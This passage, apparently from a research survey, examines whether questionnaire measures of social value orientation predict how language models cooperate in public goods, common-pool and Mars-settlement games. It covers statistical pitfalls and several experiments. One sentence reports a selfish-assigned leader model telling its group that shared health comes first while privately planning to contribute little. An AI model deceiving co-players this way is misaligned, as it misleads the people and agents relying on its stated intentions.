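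The evaluator also has to decide whose success matters. In the Mars game, players told to be selfish averaged 8.8 points, compared with 3.7 for players told to be cooperative. A score that predicted higher spending on the infrastructure could therefore also predict fewer points for the player.

### Predicting new models

Fitting a formula to models that have already played is much easier than predicting how a new one will play. A formula with ten adjustable weights and a constant can reproduce the results of 11 models almost perfectly, whatever they did. Trying many tests and reporting only the best one can also make a measure look predictive when it isn't. If an evaluator tries 15 independent tests that have no real link to group play, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

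Researchers can fix this by choosing the test and the formula before seeing the group results. Alternatively, they can leave out one model at a time, fit the formula to the others and predict the missing model's result. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once is safer still. A formula fitted to GPT-5 Mini may predict GPT-5 Nano because the two share much of their training, and then fail on a model from another company.

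### How well such tests work in people

Decades of research on people provide a benchmark. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) and *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) later found similar correlations. The three reviews share some studies, so their results are not independent.

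| Link measured in people | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SVO and cooperation in social dilemmas | 0.30 | Balliet and colleagues |
| SVO and cooperation in social dilemmas | 0.32 | Pletzer and colleagues |
| SVO and cooperation in social dilemmas | 0.28 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| SVO and giving in the dictator game | 0.32 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Expecting others to cooperate and cooperating oneself | 0.63 | Pletzer and colleagues |
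| Behaviour in one game and in a different game | about 0.40 | Thielmann and colleagues |
| Behaviour in the same game on two occasions | about 0.70 to 0.80 | Thielmann and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.3 is modest, but SVO had the strongest link to prosocial behaviour of the 51 traits that Thielmann and colleagues compared. They caution that part of its advantage probably comes from the questionnaire, whose items resemble the games. The link also varies a lot between studies. Across all the games they reviewed, they estimate that the true correlation in a new study would usually lie between 0 and 0.53.

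Some of this variation comes from the game's design. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 when players gave to a shared pool and 0.22 when they took from one, so a fishing game may be harder to forecast than a public goods game. Contrary to their expectation, SVO did not predict one-shot choices better than repeated ones. They also found a higher correlation when participants played without payment (0.39) than when they played for money (0.23). That difference would matter for language models, which usually play for points they can't exchange for anything, but Thielmann and colleagues found no sign that payment changed the link with SVO.

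SVO also predicts cooperation better when the player's own interest conflicts more sharply with the group's. Researchers measure this conflict with an index:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

R is what each player earns if everyone cooperates, and P is what each earns if nobody does. T is the payoff for defecting while the others cooperate, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. A lower K means a sharper conflict. The four-player public goods game described earlier has a K of (32 − 20)/(44 − 8), or 0.33. The two-player version that Long and Teplica used has a K of (16 − 10)/(18 − 8), or 0.6. If language models resemble people in this respect, a questionnaire should forecast play better in the four-player game than in the two-player version.

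### What people expect of others

Expectations predict cooperation about twice as strongly as SVO does. Pletzer and colleagues estimate that 0.121 of SVO's total correlation of 0.317 with cooperation is indirect, because prosocial people expect more cooperation and people who expect more cooperation cooperate more. The remaining 0.196 is direct. Selfish people also cooperated more when they expected others to. These correlations cannot prove that expectations cause cooperation, since people may justify their own choice by assuming that others will do the same. Pletzer and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because the link is equally strong whether researchers ask about expectations before or after the choice.

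A social-preference test can therefore easily include a question about what the model expects the others to do. Fischbacher and Gächter forecast the contributions of 140 people by combining the contribution tables described earlier with each person's expectations. In a separate ten-round task, the same people stated each round what they expected the others to give on average. If a person's table listed 6 tokens for an average of 10, and the person expected an average of 10, the forecast was 6 tokens. Half the sessions ran the two tasks in the opposite order, which made little difference to the tables.

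According to their tables, 55 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent never gave anything. The forecasts correlated with what people gave, but people responded to one another more strongly than their tables indicated. In each new round, people expected others to give roughly a weighted average of their own previous expectation and what the others had just given. In simulations, these expectations fell only when contributions fell, so Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline in contributions to people only partly matching one another's contributions rather than to growing pessimism.

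### Right about the group, wrong about the individual

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether a preference measured in one game carries over to another. They analysed the choices of 61 people, who each played four two-player games once without learning the results in between. In one game, people repeatedly chose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal split worth between £0 and £20 each. The point at which someone switches to the equal split shows how much they dislike being ahead. If they switch at £*x* each, the strength of this dislike is

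β = 1 − *x*/20

The average person switched at about £11, which gives a β of 0.45.

We can use this number to predict play in the public goods game, in which each player could contribute up to £10 and every £1 contributed paid 70p to both players. Contributing £1 less than the partner saves the player 30p and puts it £1 further ahead. A player with a β above 0.3 should therefore match whatever it expects the partner to give, and a player with a lower β should give nothing. A β of 0.3 corresponds to switching at £14.

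Predictions of this kind did well for the group as a whole but often failed for individuals. Suppose that 30 out of 60 people strongly dislike being ahead in one game, and 30 out of 60 contribute in another. The totals match, but if only 15 people are in both sets, knowing a person's choice in the first game doesn't help predict their choice in the second. In the same way, a test could correctly predict how much a dozen language models cooperate on average without identifying the cooperative ones. Blanco and colleagues also found one case in which the theory predicted individuals with some success but got the overall distribution wrong.

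These results come mostly from short laboratory games. Of the 33 studies that Pletzer and colleagues used to link SVO to expectations, 23 had a single round and 25 had only two players. They also cite research outside the laboratory in which prosocial people donated and volunteered more than others, so the questionnaire captures something beyond behavior in games. Forecasting is harder to study in language models than in people because there are far fewer models to compare.

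### Why more runs cannot replace more models

Running a game thousands of times with the same 11 models gives a more precise average for each model, but it still leaves only 11 pairs of scores and averages for judging whether models with higher scores cooperate more. If one unusual model creates the apparent link, the link will still depend on that model after another thousand runs.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty in a correlation is Fisher's method. It converts *r* into a quantity whose margin of error depends only on the number of models, *n*:

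z = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 95 per cent interval for z is

z ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.310. With 11 models, the margin is 1.96/√8, or 0.693, so the interval for z runs from −0.383 to 1.003. To convert each end back into a correlation, the researcher uses

*r* = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

This gives an interval from −0.37 to 0.76, so the data would be compatible with a strong link, no link or a moderate link in the wrong direction. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of models grows.

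| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 11 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 41 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |

Bin Tareaf's comparison covers about a dozen models. With 11 models, an observed correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant, which is about twice the typical human figure. Even with the 41 models that Kumar and colleagues tested, a correlation of 0.3 would fall just short of significance. A study needs about 85 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

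Counting runs as if they were models hides this uncertainty. If a researcher runs each of 11 models 100 times and enters 1,100 as the sample size, the interval shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.35, although the study still includes only 11 models.

Even the number of models can overstate the effective sample size, because models from one developer often share data and training methods. If 20 models came from five developers and those from the same developer behaved almost identically, the effective sample size would be close to five, and the interval would run from −0.79 to 0.93. The large differences between OpenAI's small models suggest that the real problem is less extreme. Fisher's method also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, but many models cooperate nearly always or nearly never, so researchers should check the result with a rank-based method.

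Unstable measurements weaken the correlation further. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means perfectly repeatable. If the true correlation is 0.3, the solo test's reliability is 0.5 and the group result's is 0.8, the expected observed correlation is about 0.19. Using more runs and more wordings reduces this weakening.

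### Simple forecasts that a test has to beat

A social-preference test is worth running only if it improves on forecasts that are already available. The simplest way to forecast a new model's level of cooperation is to use the average of the models tested so far. Even with the best possible formula, a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with that level reduces the typical error by less than 5 per cent, to √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.954 of its original size.

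Predicting the average for every model does not rank them, so a forecast of rank should be compared with random guessing. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with cooperation in groups, and both measures are normally distributed, the more cooperative of two randomly chosen models will have the higher score about 60 per cent of the time. That might justify a cheap test for a company screening many models, but it is weak grounds for trusting one model over another.

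General capability scores, which developers and independent testers already publish, are a more demanding comparison. A capable model may do well in a fishing game because it can calculate the sustainable catch, and it may also give more consistent answers on a questionnaire. Suppose that the questionnaire correlates at 0.4 with group success and at 0.5 with capability, while capability correlates at 0.6 with group success. The correlation between the questionnaire and success among equally capable models is then

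(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14

Most of the questionnaire's apparent success reflected differences in the models' capability. Estimating the correlation adjusted for capability requires slightly more models, because the adjustment replaces *n* − 3 with *n* − 4 in Fisher's formula.

A short trial of the group game is probably the hardest alternative to beat. In people, behaviour in a game correlates with later behaviour in the same game at 0.70 to 0.80, but with behaviour in a different game at only about 0.40. The trial need not take much more computing than an individual measure, since a careful slider test can use as many model calls as 20 full runs of a group game. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should give both methods the same amount of computing and keep the trial runs separate from the runs being forecast.

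A trial can still mislead if it stops too early, because an overfished lake may not run out until the third or fourth month.

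## Forecasting game choices from allocation questionnaires

Abels and colleagues have made the most direct comparison so far of language models' social preferences in questionnaires and in games. They gave three models fifteen questionnaires about dividing money, had them play three social dilemmas, and estimated from each set of choices how the models weighed their own payoff against their partner's. Without instructions about what to value, the models weighed both payoffs about equally in the questionnaires but gave the partner's almost no weight in the games. The two measures agreed much better when the prompt specified what the models should value.

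### The questionnaires and the games

The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. All three are mid-sized and can run on a research group's own hardware, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

The questionnaires contain 220 choices, including the six slider items, 52 two-option choices from a newer SVO test and 39 choices between two fixed divisions of money. In another 50, the model divides a budget at varying exchange rates, so a token it gives up may be worth more or less than one token to the recipient. In many of the others, the model weighs tokens for itself against an environmental benefit, such as a donation to an environmental organisation or the retirement of European emission permits.

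Each game lasts one to five rounds. In each round, the model and one partner each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to commit. In the public goods game, each token contributed returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor and an amount in the same range to the partner. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution in a round falls below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they spend tokens on harvesting a shared stock, and each unit of effort returns less as their combined effort rises.

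The players' choices also change an environmental score, which appears in the prompt separately from their earnings. Contributing to the public good raises this score in some scenarios and lowers it in others. A model that contributes to help its partner will therefore play differently from one that contributes to help the environment.

Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each dilemma by varying its length, the returns, the risks, the players' starting wealth and the partner's behaviour. For each combination of model, prompt and dilemma, they ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, for 1,400 games. With 25 prompts, three models and three dilemmas, the total was 315,000 games.

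The model plays with a scripted partner whose rule is stated in the prompt. For example, the partner may always contribute the same amount, copy the model's previous choice, or contribute nothing for one round after the model has given less than 5. Because the rule is disclosed, mistaken expectations about the partner cannot explain a failed forecast. This makes the test easier than forecasting play among several models that react to one another. Success on this test may therefore not carry over to such a group, and a questionnaire that fails it is unlikely to do better there.

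### Putting both kinds of choice on one scale

An answer sheet is hard to compare directly with a series of contributions, so Abels and colleagues describe both with the same formula. It gives the value of an outcome as

(*m* × [(1 − *a*) × *X* + *a* × *Y*] − *q* × |*X* − *Y*| + *e* × *E*) / 10

*X* is the model's total earnings, *Y* is the partner's, and *E* is the environmental score. The weight *m* is the importance of money, and *a* is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. When *a* is 0, the chooser ignores the partner's earnings, and when *a* is 0.5, it counts them as much as its own. The weight *q* is positive for a chooser who dislikes a gap between the two players' earnings and negative for one who likes it. The weight *e* is the importance of the environment. The values *m*, |*q*| and *e* add up to 1.

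Suppose that a contributed token returns 0.6 to each player, and that the chooser ignores inequality and the environment. Contributing a token costs the chooser 0.4 and gives the partner 0.6. Before the division by 10, the value of the outcome changes by

−0.4 × (1 − *a*) + 0.6 × *a* = *a* − 0.4

A chooser should therefore contribute if it puts more than 0.4 of its material weight on the partner. In the experiment's scenarios that pay both players at the same rate, this threshold ranges from 0.025 to 0.475, depending on the return. A chooser with an *a* of 0.5 should contribute everything in all of these scenarios, while one with an *a* of 0 should contribute nothing unless it expects to get something back in a later round.

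Models do not always pick the option with the highest value under the formula, so Abels and colleagues turn values into probabilities. The probability of choosing an option with value *V* is proportional to exp(β × *V*), where β measures how closely the choices follow the values. At a β of 0, the model chooses at random. At a β of 20, in the example above, a chooser with an *a* of 0.5 contributes 6.9 of its 10 tokens on average, and one with an *a* of 0 contributes 0.8.

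Repeated games also require planning. If the partner copies the model's last contribution, a token contributed now costs the model 0.4 but brings back 0.6 in the next round. A selfish chooser who looks ahead therefore contributes everything until the last round, while a selfish chooser who considers only the current round contributes nothing. To allow for both, the researchers calculate the probability of a choice as

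(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × *A* + ω × *N*] + ε / 11

*A* is the probability of that choice when the model looks ahead to the end of the game, and *N* is the probability when it considers only the current round. The model considers only the current round with probability ω, and with probability ε it picks one of the eleven amounts at random. Both *A* and *N* account for a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice, and *A* can give later rounds less weight.

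For each model, prompt and dilemma, the researchers estimated which combination of weights and habits best explained the recorded choices. For the questionnaires, which have no later rounds, they needed only the weights, β and ε. Sometimes several combinations can explain the same choices, so the estimates depend partly on the formula's assumptions.

### Without instructions, the questionnaires overstate generosity

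All three models had an *a* close to 0.5 in the questionnaires but close to 0 in every dilemma. At the returns in the worked example, a player with the questionnaire value would therefore contribute its tokens, while one with the value from the games would keep them. The models also gave the environment much more weight in the questionnaires than in the games, and gave inequality almost no weight in either.

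Poor planning could produce this difference, so Abels and colleagues looked separately at the final round, where there is nothing left to plan. They predicted the players' final-round outcomes from the questionnaires alone. In every dilemma, every model's choices earned it more than the questionnaires predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the questionnaires predicted a fairly balanced division but the models earned a lot and left their partners with little. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly.

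The questionnaires failed to predict play in the round most like a one-shot choice, where they should do best. They also didn't usefully rank the models on altruism, since they scored all three near 0.5, although Gemma was less self-interested than the other two in the public goods game.

The partner's earnings can hide such an error. Suppose that the threshold in the collective-risk game is 10, the partner gives 5, and both players lose everything with probability *p* if they miss the threshold. A selfish player who gives 5 keeps the other 5 for certain. If it gives nothing, it expects to keep 10 × (1 − *p*), so it does better by giving when *p* is above one half. A player who weighs both payoffs equally should give when *p* is above one third. The two choose differently only when *p* is between one third and one half. When *p* is 0.9, both would give, so an evaluator who tested the questionnaires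 at that risk would see the predicted contribution and might wrongly conclude that the model cared about its partner.

Other differences between the two settings may account for part of the gap. The recipient in a questionnaire has no other income in the task, while the partner in a game receives its own tokens every round. The questionnaires offer donations to environmental causes, while the games offer points on an environmental score, so a drop in the environmental weight does not necessarily mean that the model's priorities changed. Abels and colleagues report that the models answered the questionnaires with low reasoning effort but do not report the effort level for the games. A difference in effort could also have shifted the choices.

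The wording is another possible cause, because each dilemma had only one description. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could test this. Researchers fit a formula to a model's choices under some wordings of a task and use it to predict the choices under a wording they left out. They then compare its accuracy with that of a formula fitted directly to that wording. The paper applies the method to seven one-shot tasks, including the dictator and public goods games. Applying it to repeated dilemmas would help separate the effect of the game from the effect of its description.

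### With instructions, the agreement improves

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 persona prompts that tell the model what to value. One describes an agent that wants only the best material outcome for itself. Another describes an agent that weighs its own and other people's well-being equally but also wants to reduce inequality. The prompts use ordinary language without numbers, but all except one correspond to definite weights in the formula. (The exception describes an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.)

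The weights estimated from the models' choices broadly followed these instructions. The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the questionnaires. The table shows how the averages differed at particular targets.

| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from questionnaires |
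|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the material weight: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the material weight: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Liking for inequality: −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money: 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money: 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment: 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment: 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Both the questionnaires and the games clearly separated a persona that cares only about itself from one that cares only about others. They were much worse at recovering a mixture of priorities. In the games, the average weight on money was almost the same whether the instructions called for a third or a half. The questionnaires separated these two targets better but underestimated both.

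The last row combines very different results. A persona concerned only with the environment produced an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. An evaluator relying on the questionnaires would have expected strong conservation in all three. That forecast failed in the common-pool game, which most resembles managing a natural resource, although the environmental weight may also have been harder to identify with the formula there.

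The high correlations partly reflect how far apart the personas are. Each correlation combines all four weights, with targets that range from a strong liking for inequality to a strong dislike of it, so a model can get a high correlation just by getting the extremes right. The correlations are also across prompts rather than across models. Of the three models, Gemma followed its instructions most closely in the games (a correlation of 0.92) but least closely in the questionnaires (0.79). Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no sign that the questionnaires can identify which model will follow a persona best in the games.

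Knowing the persona prompt is not enough for an accurate forecast either. Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios left out of the fitting, using either weights estimated from other scenarios or weights fixed at their instructed values. The estimated weights predicted choices better in every dilemma on all six accuracy measures, even when both versions could adjust for planning and inconsistency. The models therefore departed from their instructions in regular ways, which an evaluator can learn by watching them play.

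### Forecasting one game from another

An evaluator who can run a few games may predict play in one dilemma better from play in another than from a questionnaire. In the persona experiments, weights estimated in one dilemma generally correlated more strongly with those in a second dilemma than the questionnaire weights did. The advantage was clearest for money and the environment. For altruism, the questionnaires did about as well with Gemma and Qwen, and Muse's altruism in the public goods game agreed more closely with its questionnaire answers than with its play in the other two dilemmas.

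Abels and colleagues then used all the weights and habits they had estimated in one dilemma to predict choices in another, without adjustment. They compared these predictions with the choices of an ideal player who follows the persona instructions exactly and plans perfectly. The predictions usually matched the model's actual choices at least as often as the ideal player's choices did. The exceptions were the forecasts of Qwen's play in the common-pool game and the forecast of Muse's public goods play from its common-pool play.

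This second comparison is strong evidence that a model's play in one dilemma helps predict its play in another, but it does not directly compare games with questionnaires. The evidence that games predict play better than questionnaires do comes from the correlations between estimated weights. The transferred estimates also had the advantage of including the model's planning habits, which no questionnaire could capture.

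For all three models and on every measure, play in the collective-risk game predicted play in the public goods and common-pool games better than those two games predicted each other. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the collective-risk game shares a personal cost of contributing with the public goods game and the need to avoid a collective loss with the common-pool game. For every model, forecasts of public goods play from common-pool play matched the resulting payoffs and environmental effects less closely than the ideal player did.

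*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) also reports that the pair of games accounted for 77.1 per cent of the variation in how well behaviour transferred from one game to the other, while the model accounted for only 2.8 per cent. Measures based on payoffs alone did not reliably predict transfer to new games. An evaluator should therefore probably choose a trial game that requires the same kind of decisions as the deployment, rather than one with similar-looking payoffs.

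The dilemmas in Abels and colleagues' experiment are unusually similar. They all use the same number of tokens, the same style of prompt, the same small set of partner rules and the same environmental framing. Using a model's choices in one of them to predict its play in a ten-round game with five unpredictable partners would be a much harder test.

### Why instructions carry over when defaults do not

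A persona prompt influences both a model's questionnaire answers and its choices in the game. Abels and colleagues started every game, and every questionnaire item or list of items, in a new conversation, so a model could not remember its earlier answers and try to match them. A persona prompt gave the model the same description of what to value each time, whereas a model without one had only the wording of the task to guide it. A question about sharing money with a stranger may call up familiar examples of fair division, while a game with rounds, returns and a stated partner rule may read more like a problem in maximising earnings. The experiment did not test this explanation. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing goals separately from the way the task presents them.

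*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives some evidence that a default preference may have little effect beyond the question that elicited it. Models chose between pairs of outcomes, and their choices formed a coherent ranking. But offering them highly ranked outcomes as an incentive did not improve their work, even when they could reason first. Various other cues in the prompt did affect the quality of their work. The tasks were not social dilemmas, so this is indirect evidence about cooperation.

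Differences produced by instructions are also easier to detect because they are larger. Suppose that a questionnaire and a game each measure the true value of *a* with random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If personas spread the true values evenly over 0, 0.5 and 1, the expected correlation between the two measurements is 0.167/(0.167 + 0.04), or 0.81. If the true values for uninstructed models have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same questionnaire and game have an expected correlation of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.04), or 0.06.

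This statistical effect can explain why default scores fail to rank similar models, but not why the average weight on the partner fell from about half in the questionnaires to almost zero in the games. Something about the change of task must have altered the models' choices.

Instructing a model to be more or less altruistic seems to shift its play in the same direction across several games. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts assigned different levels of altruism to five models. In all five, more altruism led to more giving or investment in the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles of an investment game. It had little effect in a game about risk, as expected, because altruism concerns other people.

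Longer tasks may weaken the effect of an instruction. Cook and colleagues found that several ways of steering models, including persona prompts, tended to work better in one-shot allocations than in a sequential search task. A persona that reliably changes a questionnaire score may therefore have less influence by the eighth round of a game. Abels and colleagues' dilemmas lasted at most five rounds, so they do not rule this out.

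### Assigning an orientation by prompt

Researchers can also assign a model an SVO. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) is an early use of the slider to check how well models adopt different assigned values. More recent experiments test whether an assigned orientation also changes play.

In the growing-pot game, Saponara and colleagues took the assigned scores from 56 different sets of slider answers by real participants. The prompt listed the six choices, the resulting angle and the name of its category. The researchers fitted curves to the results from all eight models. The table gives the probabilities these curves imply for two common human scores, 8 degrees (individualistic) and 37 degrees (prosocial).

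| Turn and what happens if both players always pass | Chance of taking the larger share at 8° | Chance at 37° |
|---|---|---|
| Third turn, equal split at the end | 70% | 35% |
| Third turn, nothing at the end | 74% | 50% |
| Last turn, equal split at the end | 54% | 33% |
| Last turn, nothing at the end | 90% | 93% |

In the last row, higher scores do not go with more passing, as they usually do. This makes sense because passing on that turn would leave both players with nothing, while taking the larger share still gives the other player a quarter of the pot. The models did more than associate a high score with passing. However, the prompt included both the six answers and the category label, so the experiment does not show whether the models worked from the answers or from the label.

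The assigned scores also made the models' play more like people's. The average error in predicting how often people took the larger share fell by 36 per cent in the version that ends with an equal split and by 25 per cent in the other version.

Slumbers and colleagues tested assigned orientations in group play, using their game about a settlement on Mars. The five players were given angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, and the prompt explained what the angle means. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 units of time per round on the shared infrastructure, while the player at 60 degrees spent about 7. The player at −15 degrees also used its damaging "dirty cards" 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the player at 60 degrees. These choices earned it an average of 10 points, compared with 4 for the player at 60 degrees.

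The players' individual angles did not alone determine whether a group succeeded. With the same assigned angles, settlements survived in 81 per cent of games when the players could talk and in 71 per cent when they could not. When the researchers made one player the leader, settlements survived less often under leaders with high angles than under leaders with low ones. This may be because a selfish leader can persuade others to contribute, while an altruistic leader is already contributing almost as much as it can. In one game, a leader with an angle of −15 degrees told the group that "the Port's health comes first" while privately planning to contribute very little.

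In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), altruism sometimes harmed the group. Language models harvested a shared resource, punished one another and voted on rules, and their prompts told them to be altruistic or selfish. Groups of smaller models often survived longer when their members were selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved. With larger models, altruistic groups did better. An evaluator could have predicted from the assigned orientation which groups would harvest less, but would also have needed to know whether the models could judge how much to harvest to predict how well the groups would do.

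An agent's assigned orientation may change. Lin and colleagues (2026) built agents whose SVO changes as they interact with others in simulated schools, workplaces and families, and report that this makes the agents' behaviour more natural and human-like. A score taken at the start would gradually become outdated for such an agent.

In these experiments, the researcher already knows which orientation the model was told to adopt, so the results show how well it follows an instruction. An evaluator measuring an uninstructed model needs to know instead whether its answers reflect a tendency that will appear again in a game. For a company that gives its agents a persona, the questionnaire is worth running only if it reveals departures from the instructions that also appear in play.

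No published study appears to have measured the SVO of several uninstructed models and then run groups made up only of those models. Saponara and colleagues came closest. They compared the models' own slider scores with how long each model's choices would keep the growing-pot game going, and found no detectable relationship. But with eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the typical figure in people. The models' average scores also spanned less than 30 degrees, so the study would probably have missed a modest link between SVO and play. The models also never played one another, because the researchers asked each one separately what it would do at every turn.

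## Forecasting later rounds from one-shot and first-round choices

An evaluator who distrusts questionnaires can test a model in the game itself, either by asking for a single choice or by observing only the first round. In an experiment with eleven models, first-round choices predicted fairly well how the models would rank in the last round of the same game, but not whether cooperation would rise, fall or stay level. Choices in other games were much worse predictors.

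### Eleven models over ten rounds

Bin Tareaf had four copies of each model play the public goods game described earlier and compared their contributions with those of people. People typically give about half of their points in the first round and about 15 per cent in the tenth. Eight of the eleven models came within ten percentage points of the human level in the first round, but none did in the last.

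Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, three ended where they started, and only Qwen3-32B declined. None of the eight models that opened like people went on to decline like people, so a human-like first round did not predict a human-like decline. The rules of the game do not prevent a decline, since a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperation went from giving 48 per cent of its points to 7 per cent in the same environment.

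The table lists the models in order of their first-round contributions, next to their results in two other games. All figures are percentages.

| Model | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 0 | 95 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 48 | 100 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | 89 | 7 | 50 |
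| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 | 100 | 22 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 53 | 79 | 83 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 78 | 100 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 | 94 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 79 | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 |

Bin Tareaf does not report how well each column forecasts last-round contributions, but the table has enough data to calculate it. The usual method, Spearman's rank correlation, ranks the models from 1 to 11 in each column, gives tied models the average of their ranks, and correlates the ranks. The intervals below use Fisher's method, which is only approximate for ranks.

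| Measure used to rank the models | Rank correlation with last-round contribution | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | −0.17 | −0.70 to 0.48 |
| Ultimatum offer | −0.52 | −0.85 to 0.11 |

Only the first-round contribution correlates clearly with the last-round contribution, and that correlation depends heavily on three models. Qwen3-32B started and finished lowest, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gave everything from start to finish. Among the other eight models, the correlation falls to 0.31. First-round contributions did little to separate the models between these extremes. Qwen3-14B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B all started at 50 per cent but ended at 50, 89 and 99 per cent respectively.

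The first round was also a weak predictor of how much each model contributed in the last round. Predicting that each model would contribute the same amount in the last round as in the first gives an average error of 20 percentage points, compared with 25 points when predicting the average last-round contribution of the other ten models. Even this small advantage may overstate how well the method works, because both rounds come from the same runs. Forecasts from a separate one-shot test would also be affected by the sensitivity to wording described earlier.

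Even cooperation rates measured over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma did not predict contributions in the public goods game. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95 per cent of the dilemma's rounds but was contributing nothing by the end of the public goods game. Five models always cooperated in the dilemma, yet their last-round contributions ranged from 48 to 100 per cent.

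Contributions do not rise in every experiment. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a three-player public goods game over ten rounds, a number announced in the prompt. In each round, each player gave either 10 points or nothing. Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and collapsed by the end. The researchers also gave the players selfish or cooperative personas, so a first-round average of 50 per cent could combine players that almost never give with players that usually do. The two experiments differ in their models, their prompts and the choices they allow, and no one has yet established which difference reverses the trend.

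Changing the rules can also change play in later rounds. When Bin Tareaf let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, last-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points. The same option raises contributions in people. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent the most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). An evaluator who had seen only the game without punishment would have had no warning of these falls.

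### Why ultimatum offers are partly strategic

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer only to avoid rejection. Suppose a selfish proposer divides 100 points and believes that the responder will always accept an offer of 40 but will accept 30 only half the time. Offering 40 earns the proposer 60 points, while offering 30 earns 35 on average, so it offers 40. If it believes instead that the responder will accept anything, it offers almost nothing. A proposer that wants an equal split offers 50. The two selfish proposers' offers differ by about 40 points, while the cautious selfish proposer offers only 10 points less than the fair one.

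Players contributing to a public good have no rejection to guard against, so there is no reason to expect the two rankings to agree. Qwen3-8B, for example, offered only 22 per cent in the ultimatum game but gave everything to the public pool. As a responder in a separate test, it accepted every offer, so a low offer to one of its own copies was safe. Gemma 2 9B also offered 22 per cent but rejected almost every offer in that test, so strategy is a poor explanation for its low offer.

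The separate test is another reason for caution about one-shot bargaining. Bin Tareaf presented each model with a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points and, in one version, gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. A responder maximizing its points would then reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1, did so consistently. Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points, and rejected offers of 30 or less. People are commonly reported to have a similar cutoff in the ordinary game, where a responder who rejects gets nothing. The model may have been reproducing this familiar result from its training data, in which case its choices reveal little about what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

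### Playing once and playing repeatedly

A model with fixed preferences may have good reason to defect in a one-shot game and cooperate in a repeated one. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four social dilemmas. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. In the repeated version, each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, so games last five rounds on average.

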